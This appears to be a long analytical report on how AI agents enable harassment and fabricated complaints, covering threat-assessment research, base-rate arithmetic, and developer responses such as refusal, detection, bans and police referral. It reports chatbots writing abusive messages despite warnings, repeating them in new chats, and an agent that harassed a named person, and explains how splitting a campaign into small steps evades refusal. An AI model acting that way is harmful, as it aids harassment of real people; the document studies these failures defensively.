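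Accounts are harder to get than text. The user admitted that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days of the campaign against Takaichi. A lone harasser who lost that many would have to replace them himself or pay somebody to do it, and an agent that opened hundreds of accounts would attract attention. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators at a private Chinese company who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logging in to several platforms. They also kept backup accounts and gave their invented people everyday lives. These methods probably bring one person closer to what a department can do, but those operators were professionals with paying clients.

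Agents also can't supply a police officer's authority or put up posters. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on political manipulation in Africa, concludes that campaigns combining people and AI are more likely than fully autonomous ones, because effective operations still depend on local networks. A person harassing a neighbour or an ex-wife may already have local knowledge.

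Individuals have begun to use fabricated images in this way. STOMP's *S’pore man targeted by former schoolmate who posted AI images of them* (2026) reports that a former schoolmate of a single man in Singapore claimed to be his fiancée and posted AI-made pictures of the two of them with a baby. IBTimes UK's *Man Allegedly Put Up Explicit AI Posters of Real Women* (2026) reports that a man in Queensland, Australia, is accused of putting up explicit AI-made posters that falsely presented real women as sex workers. Neither person is known to have used an agent, but the cases show that private individuals have the motive for this kind of fabrication and no longer need any skill to make a convincing picture.

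One person with AI agents could therefore probably reproduce the online part of the campaign against a single target such as Hui, but not the pressure on many targets at once or the visits from officers. This is a guess from what each task requires, since there is no published case of an individual doing this.

### One reader can be enough

A false complaint to an employer, school, licensing board or platform needs to convince only the one or two people who make the decision, and they have to read what they receive. The fact that fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts succeeded is therefore little reassurance about such complaints.

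In another case from February, OpenAI traced six tweets from a single ChatGPT batch. The most viewed, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. The least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. A harasser with no followers should expect about as few views on social media as the second account got, but a licensing board will open his letter regardless of his following. Querulous complainants knew this long before AI.

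A fabricated image can trigger an official response after fooling just one person. In Singapore, the landscaper Ye Lin used Google's Gemini to make a photograph of a crocodile at a reservoir and fooled his boss with it. The authorities launched a search and suspended water activities, and a court later sentenced him to five weeks in prison (IBTimes UK, *Landscaper Used Gemini AI Twice to Fool Boss With Fake Crocodile Photo*, 2026). He wasn't harassing anyone, but a fake photograph of a teacher with a pupil could set off an equally serious response.

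An agent also makes it easy to send a false complaint to every institution that might act on it. Suppose the complaint has a 5% chance of leading any one institution to act against the target, and the agent sends it to twenty. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The target may therefore face action even if the other nineteen handle the complaint properly.

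OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* makes a related point about the Chinese campaign, calling it "the weaponization of platform governance". OpenAI argues that low engagement is the wrong measure when operators are trying to trigger a platform's enforcement rules. This seems right about false reports, but it doesn't show that 50,000 ignored posts succeeded.

### Testing whether accounts are independent

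An institution can't count complaints properly until it knows who sent them. A school can check whether a complainant really has a child there, and call them on the number in its own records instead of the one in the letter. Meng and colleagues similarly recommend that shops ask for proof that a reviewer bought the product. But five real people can still be repeating the same story, and a few may be friends of the harasser.

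The next step is to ask each complainant how they know. Connor Desai, discussing a different study in Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*, explains that the illusion weakens when people learn how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions. An investigator could list the alleged incidents and note who personally saw or heard each one. Forty letters might describe only two incidents, one of which nobody witnessed.

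Vivid detail alone is weak evidence, since a model can produce any amount of it and an agent can add true facts about the target from public pages for a few dollars. Details that only someone present would know are more useful, particularly if the investigator asks about something the letter didn't mention, such as who else was in the room. It is best to question each person separately and by voice, because someone using a chatbot can answer an email in any character.

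Timing can also reveal a common author. In its June publication, OpenAI described a group of X accounts whose supposed owners falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. The accounts were all created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and quoted the same unrelated post within hours of one another.

Real complaints also come in clusters, for example after a newspaper story or one victim speaking out. A cautious operator can have an agent spread its letters over three months. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) points out that research on coordinated campaigns is often retrospective and that operators adapt to avoid detection. Timing is therefore a reason to look more closely at a set of complaints, but not to reject them.

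Original files are harder to fake than screenshots. An investigator can ask for the email itself, with the technical headers that record its route, or ask to see a conversation on the phone where it took place. To check a court order, the investigator can look up the court's phone number and ask the clerk whether the case exists, instead of judging whether the seal looks right. That call would probably have exposed the forged county court papers in a few minutes.

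The most convincing evidence may come from outside the messages. Paris Shears, a British mother, was the target of a campaign of fake Instagram accounts, AI-made intimate images and threatening packages. She suspected her abusive ex, and an investigator who relied on motive and history would have pursued him. But DNA eventually identified Jakob Ward, a childhood friend who had been supporting her while she confided in him about the harassment, according to Tech Times UK's *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (2026).

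Checks like these take hours, but a complaint may take minutes to write. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, Buck (2026) welcomes AI's help for people with legitimate concerns but warns that it also produces complaints far more complex than their evidence justifies. Buck runs a financial firm, so he is not a neutral source on customer complaints. Still, an office already behind with its post is unlikely to phone forty people. It could start with the few whose accounts would change its decision if true.

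### When the accusers are real

Complaints from genuine accusers often don't look independent. Women whom the same man has abused may find one another, share a lawyer and agree to complain in the same week. They may use the same chatbot to draft their statements and end up with the same phrases. Some will refuse to give their names because they are afraid of him. An official who has just learned about fabricated complaints could think one person wrote them all. The official needs to find out whether each woman is describing something that happened to her before the women spoke to one another.

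Fabrication makes real corroboration less persuasive even if nobody is careless. Suppose that 10,000 of a million teachers are guilty of misconduct, and that 100 of the guilty teachers and 41 of the innocent ones each attract five independent accusations. A school that receives five accusations would be right to believe them 71% of the time, as in the earlier example.

Now suppose that harassers fabricate five accusations against one teacher in every 10,000, regardless of guilt. This adds 100 teachers to the 141, and 99 of them are innocent. If the school can't tell which accusations are fabricated, the chance that a teacher with five accusations is guilty falls to 42%. If agents make such fabrication ten times as common, it falls to about 10%. The school then has far less reason to believe the genuine accusers, even though they have done nothing differently. These numbers are invented, but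 there is no doubt that such fabrication lowers the chance of guilt.

A guilty person could exploit this. Someone facing two true complaints might have an agent send the same board eight clumsy false ones, wait for the board to notice they are false, and then argue that all ten came from a malicious campaign. The board can guard against this by investigating the original two on their own merits, even after it finds that the other eight are false.

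Checking that complaints are independent therefore helps genuine accusers as well as innocent targets. If the school can establish that five separate people each saw what they describe, it can rule out the fabricated cases, and the probability returns to 71%. But the check can also frighten people away. Someone who fears the accused may give her name to an investigator who promises confidentiality, but not on a form that will be copied to the accused.

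## What automated messages do to the warning signs

Threat assessors read a disturbing letter to work out what kind of person wrote it. Forty letters used to mean that someone had sat down to write forty times, and a rambling letter suggested that its author might be ill. If an AI agent wrote the letters, their number and style depend mostly on how someone set up the software.

### What assessors learned from letters

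Attacks on public figures are too rare to predict directly, but an attacker almost always has to get near the target, and approaches are far more common than attacks. In the 1980s, Dietz and Martell therefore looked for features of letters that distinguish people who approach a public figure from people who only write, as they recall in *Approaching and Stalking Public Figures* (2010).

Dietz and Martell's *Mentally Disordered Offenders in Pursuit of Celebrities and Politicians* (1989) covers 214 people who had sent inappropriate letters to Hollywood celebrities and 86 who had sent them to members of Congress. Dietz and Martell chose the samples so that half had made an approach. In the full set of celebrity files, which a private security firm kept, the proportion was about 12%.

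Threats were a poor guide to who would show up in person. Of those who wrote to members of Congress but stayed away, 84% had made some kind of threat, compared with 33% of those who showed up. According to *Threatening and otherwise inappropriate letters to members of the United States Congress* (1991), this pattern held whatever the type of threat or the harm threatened. Among people who wrote to celebrities, threats were unrelated to whether they showed up.

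The people who went to Congress were also more often polite than those who did not (81% compared with 41%). Many of the visitors believed that someone was persecuting them and hoped the member would rescue them, which gave them a reason to be courteous and to visit. People who saw the member as an enemy tended to send hate mail and not visit.

Only four differences appeared in both samples. Approachers were more likely to ask for a face-to-face meeting and to telephone as well as write, and less likely to send hate mail or obscene letters. Some of these figures are based on very few people. Telephoning had a likelihood ratio of about 3 among the celebrity writers (14% of approachers against 5% of non-approachers) and about 10 among the Congress writers, but the second ratio compares ten people with one.

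In Martell's separate analysis of the celebrity letters, a desperate tone in a first letter doubled the odds of an approach, and one in the last letter before a visit raised them as much as fourfold. Anger in that last letter lowered the odds.

The files often didn't show whether a letter came before the visit, and some writers handed over their letters when they arrived. Approaching someone is also different from attacking them. Dietz and Martell still wanted staff to report and assess every threat.

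Two later British papers rely more on records than on letters. *Predictors of varying levels of risks posed by fixated individuals* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2021) used police and health data on more than 2,000 cases from a three-year period to compare people who approached with people who only communicated. Approachers were more likely to have a serious mental disorder, a history of substance abuse and a history of violence against people or property, and their motives also differed. Police usually meet people who approach, so their files on these people may simply be fuller.

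*A data-driven classification of outcome behaviors in those who cause concern* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2021) used cluster analysis, which groups similar cases together, to sort 2,118 FTAC referrals into five patterns. Three were types of communicator (incoherent offline, incoherent online, and angry or abusive), and two were types of approacher ("concerning" and "problematic"). The two papers share most of their authors and probably most of their cases, so neither independently confirms the other.

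### The eight warning behaviours

Assessors also look for changes in behaviour that may mean an attack is getting closer. Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) proposed eight such changes, and Deisinger (2021) gives their definitions in *Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors*. For *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) asked 257 people who had threatened someone which of the eight they had shown. Of the 257, 133 reported going on to commit or attempt violence. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the study's counts.

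| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Violent (133) | Not violent (124) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | 68% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Fixation | An increasingly pathological preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or as like earlier attackers | 62% | 16% | 3.8 |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the plan, which may be a test of oneself | 62% | 15% | 4.1 |
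| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity concerning the target | 65% | 17% | 3.8 |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intention to attack | 61% | 14% | 4.4 |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that seems to leave no option except violence | 61% | 19% | 3.3 |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | 83% | 73% | 1.1 |

These ratios are probably too high. The participants were paid online workers describing their own past, and anyone who ticked "yes" to everything would have counted as violent and as showing every sign. Almond and her colleagues had already excluded 88 of 345 people for answering the same question differently at the start and end of the survey. Of the 133 who remained in the violent group, 24 reported an actual or attempted homicide, a surprising number for a survey of this kind. The low ratio for threats means little,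 because only people who had made a threat could take part.

The behaviours also tended to occur together, so an assessor can't multiply the ratios as if they were independent. When Almond and colleagues tested the behaviours against one another, pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression predicted violence best.

Research on real attackers has a different weakness. Meloy (2012) reported that an early comparison of German school shooters with pupils who had only made threats found large differences in several of the behaviours, but the samples were small. He also pointed out that if assessors intervene, nobody can know who would have attacked.

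### Signs an agent can produce

A high volume of messages is the warning sign an agent can most easily produce. Dietz and Martell found that the chance of an approach rose with each letter up to the tenth and then fell. Writing ten letters took real commitment, though one person in their study sent more than 10,000 in six years, or between four and five a day. An agent could send ten messages in a morning without any such commitment from its operator, who might not know how many it had sent.

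Using several channels was another sign of commitment. A study of people who pursued the British royal family found, like the American research, that approachers were more likely to have used more than one means of communication. Telephoning a stranger takes some nerve, but an agent with the right accounts can send an email, a text and a direct message in the same minute. A threat assessor told Mother Jones (2026) about a person who got round a ban, used a chatbot to write threatening material quickly, and sent it to the targets from at least ten email accounts. The assessor was anonymous and the person may have sent everything by hand, so the case shows only that the writing has become easier.

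A letter that mentioned the target's street, sister and gym used to mean that its author had spent hours researching the target, and an assessor might have counted this as pathway behaviour. An AI agent can now gather the same details for a few dollars. It may also look up a home address because its instructions were vague, even though nobody plans to go there.

A language model adds appropriate closings and hides disordered thinking, which would make a confused and harmless person's letters look more like those of someone who approaches their target. In the Congress sample, 54% of approachers ended their letters with an appropriate closing, compared with 17% of the others. Among people who wrote to celebrities, disordered thinking was more common in those who stayed away (38%) than in those who approached (20%).

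Two of the five FTAC patterns consist of incoherent communicators. If a chatbot made their messages coherent, it would also hide signs of illness, and staff might not notice that the writer needed a doctor. For years, Dietz and Martell kept parts of their findings from the public so that nobody could use them to mislead investigators, but a person who asks a chatbot to make a letter sound professional may now mislead investigators without meaning to.

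Automation also affects energy burst, one of the three strongest predictors in the 2026 survey. If an operator changes a timer from daily to hourly, the target receives 24 times as many messages. The increase looks like a person building up to some action, even though the operator only edited one setting.

### How much a flood of messages is worth

Suppose that heavy messaging appears in 60% of people who later approach and 15% of those who don't, and that 10% of all writers approach. The first two figures are invented, and the third is close to the 12% in the celebrity files. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, and the prior odds are 1 to 9:

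1/9 × 4 = 4/9

That is a probability of 31%, three times the starting figure, so heavy messaging is a useful sign. Now suppose that agents become common and 50% of the people who never approach send just as many messages. The ratio falls to 60/50, or 1.2:

1/9 × 1.2 = 1.2/9

The probability is now 12%, hardly more than the assessor would have assumed before counting the messages.

The office also has far more work. Out of 1,000 writers, 195 used to be heavy messagers, and 60 of them went on to approach. Now 510 are heavy messagers, including the same 60 who approach. Light messaging also becomes less reassuring, because the chance that an occasional writer will approach rises from 5% to 8%.

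People who approach may also use agents. If the share of them who message heavily rose from 60% to 80%, the ratio would be 1.6 and the probability 15%. That is a slight improvement, but heavy messaging would still be much weaker evidence than before.

The sign would be useful again if an assessor could tell which messages a person had typed. The old ratio might then apply to those messages, or even be higher, because someone who types forty letters when software could write them shows unusual commitment. But readers can't reliably tell from the text alone, and people who type their own letters may also use a chatbot to improve them.

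An office with 510 people to assess might use a language model to read their letters. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, gave ChatGPT-4o an anonymised case file and a guide to the eight warning behaviours. Its ratings matched those of two trained assessors on all eight. It took less than two minutes, while the assessors took two and a half to three hours. On ten slower-changing characteristics, such as a history of criminal violence, it agreed with the assessors less.

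This was a single case, and one of the researchers, Meloy, earns money from the checklist they used. Assessing messages faster also doesn't establish who wrote them. If an agent had written 200 messages about one person, the model and both assessors might all have agreed, wrongly, that the messages showed a fixation.

### Signs that still take a person

Software can't visit someone's house for its operator, so approaching a target in person is still nearly as strong a warning sign as it was before. Of the 107 people in the celebrity sample who had approached once, at least 36 did so again, and at least 20 of those came a third time. But an AI agent can write "I was outside your flat last night" when nobody was there, so an assessor needs evidence that the person travelled, such as camera footage or a neighbour who saw him.

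Dietz and Martell listed a few features that they considered too rare to test but serious enough to override a low score. One was trying to get a weapon to attack a public figure. Buying a gun still takes money and a decision, and often leaves a record, even when software sends the messages. Another feature was a diary of the stalking, which automation could make harder to interpret. An agent's saved notes might record every address, date and unanswered message simply because the software uses them to resume work the next day.

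A last-resort tone is harder to judge because any model can write that there is no other way left, and may do so when an operator asks for "something that will make them take this seriously." The circumstances behind real desperation are harder to fake. Deisinger notes that the loss of a partner or a job often triggers it. An assessor can check whether the person has been dismissed or has just lost a court case, rather than rely on the wording.

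Confiding in others takes no effort, so automation shouldn't make it more common among harmless people, but it might lead people to confide in chatbots instead. In the 2026 survey, 61% of the violent group and 14% of the others had told a third party of their intention. If half of those people in each group had told only a chatbot, the likelihood ratio would still be 4.4, so a worried friend's call to the police would be as strong a warning sign as before. But friends would hear from only about 30% of the violent group, so a lack of reports from them would be much less reassuring.

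Gill and colleagues found mental disorder, substance abuse and past violence more often in approachers. These signs are also still useful because they come from police and health records, but an assessor needs a name to look them up. Of the people who wrote to celebrities in the 1980s, 95% gave their name, their address or both, but an agent may post from an account that has neither.

### New evidence from the agent

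If an assessor can find the operator, the operator's instructions to the agent may be better evidence than the agent's messages. They are probably the closest thing to an old-fashioned letter, because they are in the person's own words. "Write to the council every week until they answer" suggests a complaint that an answer might settle, while "Keep going until she is afraid to leave the house" shows a wish to frighten. Because the agent may have rewritten its instructions, the assessor also needs the earlier versions, which Shambaugh asked for when he appealed to the operator in his case.

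Timing can show that software was running, but it is much weaker evidence about the operator. When Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, he thought the pattern mainly reflected when American users were active, because the agent was often replying to other people. An investigator who used such a chart to guess the operator's time zone could easily have got it wrong.

How often the operator steps in may matter most. Suppose two men's agents have each sent a woman 200 emails. One man typed an instruction in March and has not opened the program since. The other reads her replies every evening, has told the agent to mention her new flat, and has replaced two blocked accounts. The campaigns may look identical to the woman, but the second man is making the kind of effort that assessors used to infer from the letters, and he warrants more concern. The first may stop as soon as a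 police officer telephones him.

These are inferences from how agents work and from older research on effort. Nobody has tested whether editing an agent's instructions every day predicts an approach.

### Chat logs as evidence of intent

People write letters to affect the recipient, so a chatbot log might seem a more honest record of what they intend. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, used the phrase "facilitated fixation" in speaking to Mother Jones to describe how vulnerable people now use chatbots to find validation for their feelings and to draw up plans they could not have made themselves. A letter to a target would rarely contain both the search for validation and the planning.

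One example is the ChatGPT log of Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. A local television station obtained the log, in which he expressed suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest. A later Mother Jones article (2026) also described an attacker who had been lonely and suicidal for months and told ChatGPT, "Women just hate me."

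Such logs look damning after an attack, but few people ever see the logs of those who asked similar questions and did nothing. The logs can indicate how common such questions are among attackers, but not how much more common they are than among other people. Novelists ask about murder, and students ask when a building is busy. Some people type violent fantasies because they believe nobody is listening, which might make what they type more candid or less serious. Logs are therefore more useful for assessing someone who has already caused concern than for identifying dangerous strangers.

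The old letters were also generally accurate where Dietz and Martell could check what writers said about themselves, and few writers had set out to mislead. Most seemed to report sincerely what they believed, however strange it was. A letter that an agent composes from a short instruction is much weaker evidence of the user's circumstances and beliefs. An assessor can recover some of that evidence from a log by separating what the user typed from what the chatbot added.

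Assessors rarely have the logs when they need them. The target sees only the messages. The company behind a chatbot can usually see what its users type, but often not on business accounts. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through such accounts, which one industry source described to Mother Jones as "often just a total blind spot". A threat assessment leader in the same article had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, mostly concerning possible violence at work. The chats were discovered only after investigations had begun for other reasons. He said most companies don't know to look for them.

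If the operator runs an open-weight model at home, the only log may be on his own computer. If he uses several companies' models, each company has only part of the record. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) similarly warns that investigators who watch extremists' public posts may miss what happens in chatbot conversations.

FTAC staff set a level of concern on the day a case arrives, so a log is more likely to help with the fuller assessment later.

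### People who report many stalkers at once

Automation also changes how assessors should judge the person who asks for help. Sheridan and James's *Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)* (2015) used anonymous online questionnaires from 1,040 people whose reported experiences met a research definition of stalking. Of these people, 128 said an organised group was stalking them. Sheridan and James judged all 128 accounts likely to be delusional, compared with 3.9% of 128 randomly chosen accounts of stalking by one person.

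Sheridan, James and Roth (2020), in *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)*, analysed 50 accounts of group stalking posted on the internet. They found that 94% of the writers described people following or watching them, and 80% described a conspiracy. Some reported implants or voices transmitted into their heads. None of the twenty who gave a reason for the stalking blamed a named person.

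The conclusion was always slightly less certain than "all 128" suggests. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, the researchers could not visit respondents or look at their phones. Even if every judgement was correct, finding no genuine case among 128 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

Organising dozens of people against one private individual used to be difficult and expensive, so a report of such a campaign was unlikely to be true even before an assessor heard the details. One person with an AI agent can now produce messages that seem to come from dozens of strangers. A woman who receives abuse from forty accounts may honestly tell the police that forty people are after her, when she is actually being harassed by one.

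Suppose that 1,000 people a year report being stalked by many people acting together, and that 20 of them are really being harassed. An officer who dismisses every report as delusional is right 98% of the time. If AI agents harass another 200 people, who also report it, he would still be right about 82% of the time, but he would turn away 220 people with a real harasser instead of 20. These figures are invented, and nobody has counted how many such victims there are.

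The details of a complaint can help tell the two apart. An agent can send messages, spread rumours and write to the target's relatives, all of which resemble what people in the 2020 study described, but it can't follow someone to work or put an implant in their body. The simplest check is to ask to see the messages, because emails in an inbox exist whatever the recipient's state of mind. An investigator can then look for signs of a common author.

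A report of harassment can also mix true and false claims. Someone who has received hostile messages from strangers every day for a month may start to suspect the man behind her on the bus. If the police find that he is just a commuter, they still have to explain the messages. People with delusions can be harassed too, and a harasser who knows that his target has a psychiatric history might expect nobody to believe the target.

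Assessors also have reason not to agree too readily. Sheridan and colleagues cite four cases of men who committed extreme violence because they believed gangs were stalking them. If an officer tells such a man that AI could well explain his experiences, he may take it as official confirmation. But sending him away does nothing for his distress. In the 2015 questionnaire, people who reported group stalking had more symptoms of depression and trauma than people with a single stalker, so they needed help whether or not anyone was stalking them.

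## What AI developers can do: refusal, detection, account bans and referral

The company that runs a harasser's chatbot can sometimes act before any assessor hears of the case. Its model can refuse to help him, its software can look for a pattern across his conversations, and its staff can close his account or call the police. None of this works if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, but Darren Zhou and Doe's ex-boyfriend both used ChatGPT, where OpenAI could see what they typed.

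### Refusal

People who ask a chatbot to draft a complaint to a licensing board, find someone's work address or summarise that person's public record usually have a legitimate reason. A journalist might ask for all three. A woman applying for a protection order might too, because she needs her ex-boyfriend's address and a list of what he has done. The model has only the request to judge from, and a querulous complainant will describe himself as the victim because he believes he is one.

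An AI agent makes a harassment campaign harder for the model to recognize, because the agent's software breaks the campaign into small steps, such as sending an attached letter to a school. Unless the software also gives the model its notes on the previous thirty letters, the model will process the thirty-first as if it were the first.

A model is more likely to recognise abuse when the request describes it. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested this on six chatbots in December 2025. They sent each chatbot 1,600 requests for a short message in which a man justifies digital abuse of a woman, such as tracking her or continuing to harass her sexually. The requests varied in his relationship to her, whether she had ever consented, and how firmly she had objected.

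| Chatbot | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.2% |
| Mistral Small | 0.0% |

Developers have released newer models since, so the ranking may have changed. The researchers counted a reply as a failure if it warned the user but still wrote the message, which seems right, since the user can delete the warning. Most of Claude's 54 failures were of this kind.

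The failures depended heavily on the woman's relationship to the man. ChatGPT wrote the message in 19.1% of cases involving a long-term partner and 3.4% of those involving a stranger. Thirty of Claude's failures involved a wife or live-in partner, and one involved a stranger. Claude also failed less often when the woman had clearly resisted. It failed 29 times when she had merely seemed uncomfortable and once when she had taken a step such as blocking the man or seeing a lawyer.

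Lyu and colleagues then put a short statement before each request, explaining that a European Union directive on violence against women would apply to it. All six chatbots refused nearly every request. The four permissive ones were evidently already able to refuse, so their developers could make them refuse more abusive requests without inventing new methods. The statement might also make chatbots refuse legitimate requests, such as a woman's request for help describing such abuse to the police. The test couldn't detect this because every request in it was abusive.

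These were single requests to chatbots, and an agent that splits up its work may never produce a request that sounds as bad. Companies' chatbots also differ widely in how they handle requests about violence. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT helped would-be attackers 61% of the time and Meta AI helped every time, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI discouraged them.

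A refusal doesn't stop a determined person. In mid-October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi. The plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI later found a YouTube channel from the campaign where no video had more than four views. The refusal may not explain this, because most of the posts that the user's unit boasted about elsewhere also failed. The exchange was useful to OpenAI mainly as evidence, because its investigators could compare the plan with what later appeared online.

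### Looking for a pattern across an account

A company that can see a whole account can look for patterns that no single request reveals. Stalking research suggests watching for a user who names the same private person for weeks, which means more than repeated mentions of a singer or a president. He may also ask a series of questions about where that person lives, works or exercises. Or he may mention that the person has blocked him or asked him to stop, then ask for help writing to them again. This last sign is probably the most telling, because the user himself has reported that the contact is unwanted. Angry language is a poorer guide, as it was in the letters to Congress.

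The company may have even better evidence when an agent is involved. If the agent handles the email, the model processes both the target's reply asking the agent to stop and the next message the agent sends her. All this is inferred from research on human stalkers, and how well such signs would work on real accounts is unknown.

The difficulty is the number of users. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to the OpenAI statement that Malwarebytes quotes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in 10,000 is using it to pursue somebody. That makes 100,000 pursuers. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

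100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000 correct flags

999,900,000 × 0.01 = 9,999,000 false alarms

A flagged user would have a 0.9% chance of being a pursuer. Spending five minutes reviewing each flagged account would take about 840,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 500 people. A rich company could afford that once a year, but if the detector ran every week and wrongly flagged as many new users each time, the company would need nearly 26,000 reviewers.

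A stricter rule could flag only accounts that show several of the signs for more than a month. Suppose it catches half of the pursuers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users:

100,000 × 0.50 = 50,000 correct flags

999,900,000 × 0.0001 = 99,990 false alarms

Now a third of the flagged users are pursuers, and the reviewers have about 150,000 accounts to read instead of ten million. But the company misses the other 50,000 pursuers, and it doesn't learn about the ones it catches until a month has passed. It would also miss anyone who set up an agent in one angry evening and never opened the chatbot again.

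These figures are invented, and they don't show that many of the people wrongly flagged would be targets of harassment. A woman with a stalker also writes about one private person for weeks. She asks where he is living now, pastes in his threats and asks how to word a message telling him to leave her alone. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, ran into this problem when they collected questions that abuse victims might ask about technology. They had marked 54 of the 193 questions in their final set as possibly coming from abusers. To tell victims from abusers, a reviewer has to work out who keeps contacting whom, which takes longer than five minutes if both claim to be the victim.

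### Memory and privacy

A company can only notice a pattern that takes a month to appear if it keeps a month of conversations and runs software across them. People confide in chatbots about illness, sex and their marriages, and almost none of them are harassing anyone. As a compromise, the software could keep only a record that certain signs had appeared, and staff could open the conversations once several signs had accumulated. Even then, a user who spreads his activity over several accounts would be hard to follow.

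A chatbot that stops helping a user in one conversation may start again in the next. Lyu and colleagues told the chatbots, within a conversation, that the message they had just written was harmful, and the chatbots agreed every time. But when the researchers repeated the requests that had produced harmful messages in new conversations the same day, ChatGPT and Claude each wrote the message again in more than 96% of cases. The rates were no lower a week later.

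Saved memory could fix this by giving the model a note that the woman had asked for no contact. It could also make things worse if the note records the man's opinion that she is manipulative, because every new conversation would then start from that opinion.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced measures that use recent conversations in this way. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will become more cautious with information that people could misuse. OpenAI is also working on automated ways to step in when someone fixates on seriously harming another person, and it plans to let ChatGPT end such chats. Because these measures all concern violence, a man who only wants to get his ex-wife fired would probably not trigger any of them.

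### Answering a fixated user

Clinical experience suggests how a chatbot might answer someone like the man with the phone mast, though none of it comes from trials with chatbots. The chatbot could help him write one clear letter to the telephone company, because he is entitled to object to a mast. It could also mention that his MP had already taken his side, which is hard to reconcile with a plot. If he asks what the MP is secretly doing, it should answer that it has heard only his side and can't know.

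For the same reason, a chatbot should not diagnose or score someone who isn't in the conversation. Doe's managers might never have received a report rating her character if ChatGPT had declined to rate it. If a user mentions a sister who thinks he is overdoing it, asking him what worries her is more useful than explaining her doubts away.

Warning a user about a harmful letter isn't enough if the model then writes it. *Same violence, different answer* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) gives an example in which the user was the victim rather than the abuser. A woman asked for help apologising to a boyfriend who wanted to track her phone. Gemini 3.5 Flash warned her that this was manipulation, then drafted a letter agreeing to the tracking. A stalker who received a similar response would presumably ignore the warning and send the letter.

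OpenAI's plan to end chats is harder to judge. Ending a chat stops the chatbot from agreeing with the user, which matters if such agreement turns suspicions into delusions. But a lonely man may have nobody else to tell him to leave the woman he is fixated on alone, and someone like the businessman with the mortgage may see the chatbot as another enemy.

Refusing to write the letter but keeping the conversation open would probably do less harm than ending the chat.

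### Account bans

A ban immediately cuts the user off from his saved notes and past conversations, and it stops any agent that depends on the account, even in the middle of a campaign. This may be enough to stop someone who set up the agent in anger, since he would have to be just as angry again to rebuild it.

More committed people open another account. Eight months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the shooter, who had a second account, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. A company can look for returning users by comparing phone numbers, payment cards or devices. But a man may share a computer with the wife he is harassing, and banning the device would cut her off too.

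He can also go to another company. Four of the six chatbots in the December 2025 test refused almost no requests, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that the most permissive popular chatbot determines how safe everyone is. The Chinese operation ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own machines, so no developer could ban its users. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh already used several providers, so losing one might have delayed the agent only briefly.

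A ban also stops the company from seeing what the user writes. If the company tells nobody else, the target may be worse off, because the user is now angry about losing his account and no one is reading what he writes. This is a reason to decide about referral at the same time as the ban.

Companies need an appeal process because some bans are mistakes, but the reviewer should read more than the flagged conversation. A wider review might have found the reports about Doe before OpenAI restored her ex-boyfriend's account. Targets of harassment also need a way to appeal, particularly those whose only diary of the harassment is in their chatbot conversations.

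### When to tell the police

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's conversations several times the previous June. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to the Canadian government, write that employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided the conversations did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account instead. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes that threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others."

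After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for reporting accounts more flexible. The criteria now take into account that a user may be about to attack someone without ever discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company wrote that it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria.

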